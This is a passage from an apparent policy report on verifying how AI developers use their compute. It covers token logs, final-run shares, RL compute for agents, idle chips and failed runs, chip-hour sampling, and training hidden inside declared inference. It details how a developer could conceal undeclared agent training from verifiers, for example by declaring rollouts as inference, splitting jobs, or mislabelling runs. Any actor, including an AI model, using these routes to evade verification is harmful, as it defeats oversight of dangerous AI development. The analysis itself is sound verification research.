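Metered token logs would help most. Developers that bill by the token already need to know which customer used which model, when, and how many tokens of each kind. If the developer also recorded the type of chip, the verifier could run a sample of similar requests on trusted chips, measure the throughput and convert the log into chip-hours. This would replace the guesses about model size, caching and mix. The verifier would also need the developer's real batch sizes and serving software, because a test that served one request at a time would greatly overstate the chip-hours that honest inference needs.

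If the remaining error were 10%, it would amount to about 4% of the fleet in the example of the 1,000-chip cluster, where inference took 40% of the chip-hours. The earlier detection-threshold example assumed 5%, so even good logs leave a substantial gap unexplained unless throughput is measured very accurately.

A log can contain invented requests, so the verifier also needs evidence from customers. Auditors routinely ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe, and a verifier could ask a developer's customers to confirm their token counts too. Because revenue is concentrated in large customers, a few letters could cover a large share of it. Five customers made up roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. The verifier would have to check that the customers are independent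 companies, since a developer could buy its own service through a shell company. For sales through a partner cloud, the cloud would have to confirm the usage. Subscribers can confirm what they paid but usually not how many tokens they used.

These records expose some private information even without the text of any request. A customer's token counts over time can reveal when it launches a product, how much of its work it has automated and whether it is moving to a competitor. The verifier could receive a log with random numbers in place of customer names, and learn the names only of the customers it selects for confirmation. The five largest customers would still be easy to recognise from their volumes.

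Re-running the actual requests would reveal much more private information, because prompts can contain source code, medical questions or legal advice. A verifier can measure throughput with dummy text of the same length, which reveals none of this but does not prove that the logged requests took place. Paying customers can confirm their own requests. Free and internal use has no paying customer to confirm it, so the verifier would have to inspect some real requests or accept a larger error for that part of the declaration.

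## Declared training and the compute that reinforcement learning of agents takes

Customers can confirm that a developer served them, but training runs have no customers to confirm them. For a released model, a verifier can at least compare the declared operations with the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Most of the compute that developers use for research and development (R&D) does not lead to a released model, so the verifier cannot make this comparison. A developer could hide an agent programme in that compute, so the verifier needs to know how much of it there is and how little of it an agent would take.

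### What goes into a model

| Work | What the chips do |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Train a new model to predict the next token in a very large body of text |
| Continued pre-training | Do the same to an existing model with narrower data, such as code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Train the model to imitate good example answers |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust its weights |
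| Synthetic data | Run an existing model to write training examples |
| Experiments | Try out any of the above, usually on a smaller scale |

The final run is the pre-training and later training that directly produced a released model. Developers also spend compute on models they never release and on trials that only help them choose a method. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such trial. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, wanted to know whether more continued pre-training would improve the results of RL, so it gave a small model three different amounts and put each version through the same RL run. All of this compute went into learning how to train a much larger model.

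### Final runs as a share of R&D compute

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this was one year's share of a two-year cost, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and total R&D compute at $5 billion. The final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending. OpenAI's "training" figure was about six times the cost of those final runs.

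Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose listing documents include R&D compute.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |

They matched each company's spending with models released about a quarter later, since developers pay for a model's compute before its release. For most models they used the cost formula described earlier.

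These shares are rough. If OpenAI spread its research compute over four years instead of two, its R&D total would be $7 billion and its share about 7%. For GPT-4.5, probably the largest of OpenAI's final runs in the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only compute it bought from others, so its true share may be lower.

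All three figures are shares of spending. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in experiments than in a well-prepared final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. A balance in chip-hours is closer to the spending figure, because a developer pays for a rented chip whether or not it runs efficiently.

The cluster in the opening example used almost three times as many chip-hours for declared training as for research. If "declared training" means final runs, those proportions would probably be reversed at a real frontier developer. The verifier could then check the small training entry well but would have to take most of the very large research entry on trust.

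### One step of reinforcement learning for an agent

Composer 2 is a coding agent. It reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web until it considers a task finished. Cursor trained it by repeating a cycle:

1. The training system picks a task, such as a bug to fix, and opens the relevant code in an isolated virtual machine, called an environment.
2. The model makes several separate attempts. In each rollout it takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.
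3. The system scores the result of each attempt, mainly on whether the code is correct.
4. The system compares the scores and changes the model's weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely.
5. The chips that generate rollouts receive the new weights.

AI chips perform steps 2 and 4, while ordinary processors run the environments. Cursor's platform manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster.

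The chips for the two steps can be in different places. Cursor used AI chips in three regions, and another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts in the United States and Europe. After each training step, the training cluster sent out only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with 1.04 trillion weights. A verifier who inspected only the training cluster would have missed the rollouts, even though Cursor decided what the chips that generated them ran.

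#### A formula for the compute

With the earlier figures of two operations per weight to read or write a token and six to learn from it, the compute for an RL run is as follows, where active weights are those the model uses for each token:

> generation = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × 2 × active weights
>
> updates = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × 6 × active weights

"Tokens per attempt" includes what the model writes and what its tools return. The formula assumes caching. Without caching, an agent that makes 200 tool calls in a 200,000-token rollout would process about 20 million tokens.

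Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, with hundreds of tool calls. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 100,000 such tasks, making 16 attempts at each and using 200,000 tokens per attempt. If the model writes half of the tokens, generation averages about 5% of peak under the utilisation rates assumed earlier (3% for writing and 30% for reading). The updates run at an assumed 30%.

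| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 × 16 × 200,000 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Generation | 3.2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Updates | 3.2 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| H100-hours for generation | 6.4 × 10²² ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 5%) | 360,000 |
| H100-hours for updates | 1.9 × 10²³ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 30%) | 180,000 |
| **Total** | | **2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 540,000 H100-hours** |

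At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.1 million. It would occupy the example cluster of 1,000 H100s for about 22 days, or a fleet of 100,000 for less than six hours. Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but two-thirds of the chip-hours. A verifier who estimated chip-hours from the operations alone, assuming the 30% utilization typical of training, would therefore expect 240,000 instead of 540,000.

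The total is proportional to rollout length, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each. If rollouts were only as long as the 14,286 tokens per task that Cursor reports for Composer 2.5 on its own benchmark, the run would take about 39,000 chip-hours, though the token count may leave out the text the model reads. An ambitious developer's run, with a million tasks, 64 attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, would take 200 times as much compute as the example. That is 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 108 million chip-hours, or about $216 million at the same price.

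*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so an input of 100,000 tasks across several fields is plausible. A million long tasks would be much harder to collect. Harder tasks also need more attempts, because the model fails most of them at first.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

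Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Published reinforcement learning (RL) runs for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, varied widely in size. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 2 trillion tokens. That stage cost roughly $1 million and used about 20% as much compute as the underlying model's pre-training. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed less than a thousandth as many operations as Nvidia's run.

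Before the two smaller runs, Nvidia and Microsoft used supervised fine-tuning to train their models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, respectively. The figures for their RL stages therefore exclude the compute used to generate that reasoning, and some of that compute may have run on another company's chips. A developer could similarly reduce the compute it needs to train an agent by using records of other agents at work. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If those exchanges served as training data, the compute used to generate them would have run on Anthropic's chips and appeared in Anthropic's declared inference.

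For the largest developers, outsiders have only estimates, charts and marketing claims. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reads a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 as meaning that RL was using as much compute as pre-training. He thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Kourabi and Patel put Google much lower, at under 5% for all the post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They believed that Google's post-training remained small compared with other laboratories' even after it increased for Gemini 3.

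| Model | Compute after pre-training, relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% (RL only) | Published training details |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% (RL only) | Published chip-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| OpenAI's o-series, to early 2025 | 1% to 30% | Range assumed by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% (RL only) | Estimate from published details |
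| Grok 4 | About 100% (RL only) | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| Composer 2.5 | Perhaps 570% | Cursor's claim, interpreted below |

The highest figure comes from Cursor's product page for Composer 2.5, which puts 85% of the model's compute into "additional training and RL". That share includes continued pre-training as well as RL, both of which Cursor applied to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor's additions took 5.7 times as much compute as that training. RL alone took less, but Cursor does not publish the split.

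Cursor's own compute accounts would include none of the compute used for Kimi K2.5's original training, so a verifier who looked only at the size of Cursor's fleet would underestimate what Cursor could build. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute in total.

#### The dispute about returns

Ord argues that RL compute brings poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times more RL compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times more compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, a developer would need 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. The early increases in RL added little to total training compute only because RL began so small. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training,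 another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

Epoch AI agrees that most of the gains from RL come with longer answers, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from additional compute as a standard one. Developers had little reason to make RL efficient while it used so little compute, and they have probably made it more efficient since.

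On either view, a developer that begins with a base model that has had little RL would get the cheapest gains first. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. In Epoch AI's illustrative, round figures, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods could match a model that had previously needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

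Ord's figures also suggest a way to make a secret programme smaller. If ten times more RL improves an agent about as much as three times more inference, a developer could cut the RL run tenfold and let the finished agent use three times as many tokens on each task. The large run above would shrink from 108 million chip-hours to about 11 million, but the developer would need more inference compute each time the agent worked.

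### How much of a fleet an undeclared agent would need

The compute an undeclared programme needs depends mainly on whether the developer already has a suitable base model. If the developer has declared a base model and trained it openly, its pre-training is already counted in the balance, and the programme adds only the RL. Starting from scratch adds pre-training, for which the table uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the small programme (the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1) and 10²⁶ FLOP for the large one. The table assumes 30% utilisation throughout. The last two columns give shares of a fleet's chip-hours over 90 days.

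| Programme | Chip-hours | Fleet of 100,000 H100s | Fleet of 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small RL run on a declared base | 0.54 million | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| Small RL run, with its own base | 3.4 million | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Large RL run on a declared base | 108 million | 50% | 5% |
| Large RL run, with its own base | 202 million | 93% | 9% |

With the errors in the earlier example, a verifier could reliably detect undeclared work only if that work used at least 28% of the fleet. Both large programmes exceed that share on a fleet of 100,000 chips, but all four programmes fall far below it on a fleet of a million. The small run on a declared base needs no more than 250 chips working for the whole 90 days.

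These figures leave out experiments. If final runs also make up 10% to 23% of R&D compute in a secret programme, the large RL run on a declared base would need about 480 million to 1.1 billion chip-hours with experiments included. That is 22% to 52% of the larger fleet, which a verifier might well notice. The small run would still need less than 0.3%.

A violator can probably avoid many of these experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier might spend less on exploration because they can learn what works from the leaders. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax's higher share of final runs fits the idea but Z.ai's share doesn't. The argument is stronger for a developer that openly trains coding tools with RL, because it would already have working software and a tested method. It could also truthfully declare that most of its experiments were for the tools.

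A developer may get its rollouts from paying customers. Cursor puts versions of Composer into its product, uses customers' reactions as the reward, and releases improved versions several times a day. The chip-hours for those rollouts are ordinary inference, and a developer could honestly declare them as such. In the worked example, the developer would then have only the 180,000 chip-hours of updates to hide. Finding rollouts inside declared inference requires evidence beyond total chip-hours.

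#### How much unassigned compute an honest developer needs

On Epoch AI's assumptions, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Of this, $1.8 billion went to inference and $0.5 billion to final training runs, leaving $4.5 billion, or 66%, for research, trials, synthetic data and unreleased models. At $2 per chip-hour, $4.5 billion would pay for about 257,000 chips running all year. The share would be 60% if research compute was spread over one year and 74% if it was spread over four. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but this figure is not strictly comparable because it includes final runs.

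An honest developer therefore needs to use well over half of its fleet for work that yields no product. It could still use its job records to assign most of those chip-hours to projects, leaving only the rest unlabeled. The size of the unlabeled share is unclear because companies rarely disclose how they allocate research compute. It probably varies, since researchers start many small jobs and cannot predict which ideas they will pursue.

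A verifier might let developers leave a small share of their compute unlabelled to spare researchers the paperwork. On a fleet of a million H100s, a 5% allowance would be just large enough for the whole large RL run. A 0.025% allowance would still leave room for the small run, and an honest research department would have to account for nearly every experiment. For a developer with a fleet of this size and a good base model, no percentage seems to be both generous enough for ordinary research and too small to train an agent.

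A limit on the size of each unlabelled job would be harder to exploit than a limit on their total. The updates in the worked example take 180,000 chip-hours, and a single job of that size would stand out among trials that take a few hundred each. But the developer could divide the run into shorter jobs that each continue from the weights the last one saved, so the verifier would also need records of which saved weights each job started from.

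### Why a reasoning tool and an agent can cost the same

The formula for RL compute has no term for autonomy. A developer that trained a permitted mathematics tool on a million problems, with 16 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, would generate 3.2 × 10¹¹ tokens. This is the same number as for the agent in the worked example, and on the same model it would take the same 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

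Training the mathematics model may even take more chip-hours than training the agent. The mathematics model writes nearly all of its tokens itself, while an agent also reads files and the output of its tools, and reading uses the chips more efficiently than writing. If generation ran at 3% instead of 5%, the mathematics run would need about 780,000 chip-hours, 44% more than the agent's. A developer could therefore declare a mathematics run, train an agent instead and have chip-hours left over.

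Aguirre's rule might also permit a narrow, highly capable agent if people manage it with care. Composer 2.5, for example, works on its own for hundreds of steps, but Cursor built it for software development. A developer could train a general agent with the same software, chips and number of rollouts by adding tasks from many other kinds of work, and the added generality might not show in the compute.

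The tasks themselves leave records. Kourabi and Patel describe more than 35 young companies that build environments for AI developers, including imitations of Slack, Gmail and Salesforce in which a model can practise office work. An imitation website often costs about $20,000, and they report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Buying 300 would cost about $6 million, which is little next to a compute bill in the billions but would cast doubt on a company's claim to be training a mathematics tool. A developer that built its environments in-house would have no such invoices, so the verifier would have to look for the staff who built them and the ordinary servers that ran them.

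## Idle chips, failed runs and research allocations

A developer can have a large remainder of unexplained compute without having trained anything in secret. Some of its chips may still be in crates or under repair, others may be waiting for customers, and a crash may have wiped out days of computation. To decide how much idle and lost time to accept as documented, a verifier needs to know how much each cause usually accounts for and which records can support it.

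Developers already keep most of these records for their own purposes. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, logs when each job started and stopped. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a training run from which the run can resume.

| Cause | Records an honest developer already holds | Checking it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered but not installed | Delivery notes, test results, power-on dates | Easy: compare with the supplier's shipping records |
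| Waiting for power | Warehouse inventory, grid connection dates | Easy while the chips are in storage |
| Spares and repairs | Repair tickets, health-check logs | Fairly easy for parts sent back, harder for standby chips |
| Held for peak demand | Request logs, power readings | Possible only with readings from the time |
| Interrupted and abandoned runs | Scheduler logs, error codes, checkpoints, incident reports | Possible if the checkpoints survive |
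| Small experiments | Scheduler logs, often without a stated purpose | Hard |

### Chips that are not running yet

According to Epoch AI, roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. A verifier who assumed that every chip sold was running would be unable to account for 20% to 40% of the world's AI compute, even if every owner declared its workloads honestly.

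The gap is this large because the stock of chips has been growing fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate, chips sold in the last quarter make up 24% of the total and chips sold in the last two quarters make up 42%. If the stock only doubled each year, a one-quarter delay between sale and use would leave 16% of chips not yet running, and a two-quarter delay would leave 29%.

Delays also differ between companies and over time. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it took weeks. Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker before the cloud company has received the chips. For Google, assuming a one-quarter delay gives around 4 million H100e in operation, whereas the 69% operating share that Epoch AI uses elsewhere gives about 3.4 million. The difference is about a third of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to DeepMind.

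Power-on dates would replace these assumptions. Reflection AI, which trained Beam, stress-tests the chips and connections of every new or repaired server for 2 to 2.5 hours, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A verifier could compare the dates of these tests with the supplier's shipping records and the site's electricity use.

Some chips wait longer because their site doesn't have the electricity to run them. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* relays an October 2026 Business Insider report based on internal emails. Amazon's cloud division expected about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 server racks, followed by another $3 billion a month, and some of the equipment was in warehouses. At the $18,000 per H100e used earlier for Blackwell servers, $5 billion buys about 280,000 H100e, but the emails do not establish that all of this equipment is idle. Infobae's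 *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that at least one team had no clear plan for moving the incoming racks into data centres, but Amazon denied lacking an overall deployment plan.

Figures for the whole industry are much weaker. Infobae cites Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, who estimated in September that $200–300 billion of chips might be in storage or without power. At $18,000 each, that would be 11 to 17 million H100e, or more than half of everything sold by the end of 2025. This seems high, even allowing for sales since then. Lack of electricity is only one cause of idle chips. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) also lists unfinished buildings and faulty system design. Construction is often late. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cites a Bloomberg report that between a third and a half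 of the sites planned for the year will probably be delayed or canceled.

A claim that chips are in storage is among the easiest to check, because inspectors can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the owner's inventory and switch on a few. Once the racks have moved, the best evidence is the date the utility connected the extra power. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips and can need 142 kW, so 280,000 H100e would fill about 1,500 racks and need more than 200 MW. A utility would have records of a new load that size.

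Connected sites may also receive less power than their contracts state. An Nvidia executive quoted in TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* said a customer who signs for 100 MW gets 93 MW with luck. If that is typical, a fleet estimate based on contracted power would be about 8% too high.

### Spares, repairs and capacity for busy hours

Probably only a small share of a fleet is under repair at any time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each interruption put a server out of action for three days, about 0.7% of the servers would be under repair at any time. Meta can also keep a few GPUs on standby, because finding replacements after a failure can otherwise take up to five minutes. New clusters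 have more faults. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models on a cluster that was not yet in production, which made faulty GPUs more likely and required extra maintenance and testing.

Capacity held for busy hours could be much larger, and developers rarely publish it. If average demand were 60% of the peak and a developer kept 10% more capacity than the peak requires, 45% of its serving chips would be idle on average. Supplying the 290,000 chip-hours of inference in the example cluster would then leave another 240,000 chip-hours idle, a third of the fleet's total and eight times the remainder.

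The example cluster has no room for that many, and real developers have good reason to fill quiet hours with jobs they can pause. Reflection AI's scheduler pauses low-priority work when a more important job needs chips. The verifier could check a claim of idle serving capacity by comparing request logs with power readings from the same servers and hours, but a monthly bill would not be enough.

### Interrupted and abandoned runs

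Most large training runs need every chip to work at the same time, so a single failure sends the whole run back to its last checkpoint. The best-known record of such failures is from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives these figures, along with those for ByteRobust, a recovery system built by ByteDance.

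| Run | GPUs | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, with ByteRobust | 9,600 | 97% |
| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 | 77% |
| Meta at larger scale, full restarts | About 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta at larger scale, partial restarts | About 100,000 | 80% |

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to recover, which can leave as little as 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Restarting only the part of the run that contains the failed chip raises the share of time spent training to 80%. No single allowance for lost time suits all these runs. An allowance of 10% would leave 13% of the Beam run's chip-hours unexplained but would be more than twice what Meta's recurring job needed.

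The Beam run also shows how a verifier could test a claim of lost time. It occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. About 740,000 of those chip-hours did not contribute to the final model, which is more than the 540,000 H100-hours needed for the small reinforcement learning run in the earlier example. The cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, so a verifier would move about 250,000 chip-hours to another entry.

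Interruptions took the remaining 80 hours or so of the run. Training resumed after 103 interruptions, with a median delay of 9.7 minutes. If every delay had been that long, they would have totaled only about 17 hours. Repeated work and unusually slow recoveries presumably explain the rest. A verifier could check this, because the engineer on call logged the time and remedy of each failure, and the system saved a checkpoint every 250 steps.

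The verifier also has to watch for double counting. After a restart, Beam took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal utilisation. Its developers record this recovery period as lower MFU, so a verifier who uses their average MFU of 18% should not also accept those minutes as lost time.

Automatic records are usually better than human ones. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 GPUs over 55 days, the operators identified failures mainly from numeric codes that the GPU driver wrote to the system log. The incident records in *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of an 800-GPU cluster, came from Slack messages with imprecise times. Only 0.3% of that cluster's jobs ended with the status "failed". Some of those had software errors, and staff had cancelled other jobs by hand after hardware faults, so the scheduler's label doesn't reliably show how much work a developer lost.

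An abandoned run leaves no finished model, but it may leave checkpoints. If two consecutive checkpoints survive, a verifier can repeat the steps between them on trusted chips and see whether the result matches the second. A full checkpoint of Beam's pre-training took 7.7 terabytes. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for 2 terabytes of solid-state storage, so storing one checkpoint would cost about $350. Storing a hundred would cost about $35,000, or about 0.5% of the cost of the run's chip-hours at $2 each.

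Reinforcement learning can lose work that never reaches a checkpoint, and only logs can document the chip-hours that work used. When an inference server failed during Beam's largest reinforcement learning run, the interrupted rollouts restarted from the beginning. One fault affecting several racks lost about 7% of the rollout groups in a batch.

### Experiments that nobody itemises

Research and trials take most of a frontier developer's compute, and small experiments are the hardest part to document. The scheduler records each job's size, duration and user, but often not its purpose. The usual mix of jobs is also an unreliable standard for comparison, because it can change during a project. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs on 17 to 32 servers dominated from mid-January to early March 2025, and medium-sized jobs took over as the project moved to fine-tuning.

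Researchers can supply some of the missing evidence, just as customers can confirm inference workloads. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees view their employer's claims, including how it divided compute among projects, on a computer that both sides supervise. An employee who knew that a listed experiment never took place could then report the false entry. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, so many people may be able to contradict a false claim. However, a developer could restrict a secret project to a few trusted staff.

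### Checking a random sample

A verifier cannot investigate every crash, repair and experiment, but it can choose some of them at random. If a fraction f of the claims is false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all true is (1 − f)ⁿ. Therefore:

> chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the claims are false, checking 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 ÷ f, where f is the fraction of claims that are false, and it hardly depends on the total number of claims.

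| False share of claims | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% | About 12,000 |

On a fleet of a million H100s over 90 days, the large reinforcement learning run in the earlier example took 5% of the chip-hours and the small one 0.025%. Sampling could expose the large run with few checks, even though it is far below the 28% detection threshold. Finding the small one would take about 200 times as many. The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false claim it examines. If it recognises only half of them, detecting a false share of 5% takes 119 samples.

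#### Weighting by chip-hours

These figures apply only if the verifier samples by chip-hours. Suppose a developer lists 10,000 experiments totalling a million chip-hours, and ten of them, at 10,000 chip-hours each, are false. If the verifier picks experiments at random with equal probability, 59 samples have about a 6% chance of including a false one. If it picks chip-hours that way, the chance is 99.8%, because the false experiments account for 10% of the total. Dividing a large job into many small ones does not change the result of sampling by chip-hours.

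The simplest method is to draw a chip from the registry and an hour from the period at random, then ask what that chip was doing. Any hour on any registered chip can be drawn, so the method covers claims of idleness and repair as well as jobs. It doesn't cover chips missing from the registry.

#### Fixing the records first

A developer that knows which hours the verifier will examine could prepare records for those hours alone. The order of events should prevent this:

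1. The developer closes its log for the day and gives the verifier a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log.
2. At the end of the period, the verifier draws random chip-hours, using random numbers that neither side controls.
3. The developer reveals the entries for those hours, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
4. The verifier compares the entries with other evidence, such as power readings, checkpoints or the researcher named on the job.

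Baker and colleagues similarly propose using hashes to choose which usage data a developer must keep. They warn that if the verifier selects requests while the model is still answering them, the developer could respond by changing what it runs.

An honest developer's log will also contain mistakes. If 1% of its entries are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including at least one mistake. A rule that treated any wrong entry as a violation would wrongly flag nearly half of such developers, so the first wrong entry should lead to more samples from the same project or cluster.

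### A cap or a complete list

A verifier could require developers to record every job, or let them use a fixed amount of compute without recording each job. The allowance puts no burden on researchers until they use it up, and it reveals nothing about their work. On a very large fleet, however, even a tiny percentage is enough compute for a small undeclared run. Baker and colleagues think imprecise methods suit rules under which a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern. They expect such fractions to matter less early in a regime, before algorithms improve and fleets grow.

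Physically restricting a group of chips' outside connections could make a cap safer. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a group cannot take part in a larger parallel training run, whatever it is computing. A group of 64 H100s would need nearly a year to complete the small run, which takes 540,000 chip-hours. The restriction is less effective for reinforcement learning because separate groups can generate the rollouts, though one group would still need about four months for the updates. Researchers would also have to itemise experiments that test how a method behaves at large scale.

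Listing every job takes some of the researchers' time. If they ran 10,000 jobs a month and spent a minute describing each, the total would be about 167 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. Keeping records takes little compute. Reflection AI kept detailed timing records throughout Beam's training with negligible overhead, and used them to calculate lost time automatically.

Confidentiality is the larger concern, since a list of every experiment would reveal which methods a developer is trying and which have failed. Hashes and sampling reduce this exposure, because the developer records every experiment but reveals only the entries sampled. A verifier that drew 59 samples from 10,000 jobs would see at most 0.6% of them. A verifier that drew the 12,000 samples needed to find a very small programme could learn a great deal about the developer's research, unless software on trusted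 computers checked the entries and reported only whether each one passed.

For large developers, a complete private list with sampled disclosure therefore looks better than a cap. A verifier could exempt small developers entirely, without examining any workloads, by setting a threshold on total capacity, which Heim and colleagues suggest for identifying the few cloud customers that matter. But the example cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish the small run in about 22 days, so exempting clusters of that size would let their owners train a small agent without anyone checking.

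## Training concealed within declared inference

Random checks of idle time, failed runs and experiments do not test whether the declared inference took place. A developer can record a secret training run as inference without changing the amount of compute attributed to those three categories.

### Why the totals still add up

Suppose the example cluster of 1,000 H100s uses 190,000 chip-hours in a month to serve users and 100,000 to train an undeclared agent, and the developer declares all 290,000 as inference.

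| Evidence | Honest month | Month with hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the fleet | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cloud bill at $2 per chip-hour | $1.44 million | $1.44 million |
| Declared inference | 290,000 chip-hours | 290,000 chip-hours |
| Remainder | 30,000 chip-hours | 30,000 chip-hours |
| Chip-hours that served users | 290,000 | 190,000 |

When training is concealed within declared inference, only the last row changes, and no invoice includes it. The electricity bill may differ slightly, but probably by less than the uncertainty in the power bound described earlier. Token logs and customers' confirmations can be used to check the last row for paid use, but they work much less well for free and internal use.

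A developer can also train on capacity that its declared inference leaves unused. It still serves every token it declares, so its token logs match the declaration.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because most of the work is inference. In the earlier example of a small agent run, generating rollouts took 360,000 of the 540,000 chip-hours. A chip does the same work when it generates a rollout as when it runs the same model as an agent for a customer. A developer that declares rollouts as inference therefore describes the chips' work accurately and omits only that it used the results for training.

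### Matching each chip-hour to a declared workload

Baker and colleagues' option C looks at what the chips were doing hour by hour. Each kind of work leaves a physical signature, a pattern over time in something a sensor can measure, such as power or current. The check has four steps:

1. The developer declares every kind of work its chips do.
2. The verifier obtains a signature for each kind.
3. Sensors record the chips throughout the period.
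4. The verifier accepts the hours that match a declared signature and adds the rest to the remainder.

This method needs a reliable signature for every declared workload, and Baker and colleagues list predicting these signatures as an open research problem. Unlike options A and B, the method does not depend on an assumed utilisation rate or an estimate of operations per joule.

Baker and colleagues would record the signatures on the verifier's own hardware, so the signatures would also have to match workloads on the developer's chips. Scher and Thiergart describe recording them on the developer's chips during temporary access. Signatures recorded this way do not have to carry over from other hardware, but the developer has a chance to interfere with the recording.

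A verifier could instead use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings of training and other work how to label new ones. Unlike a signature check, which tests for any difference from the declaration, it tests specifically for training.

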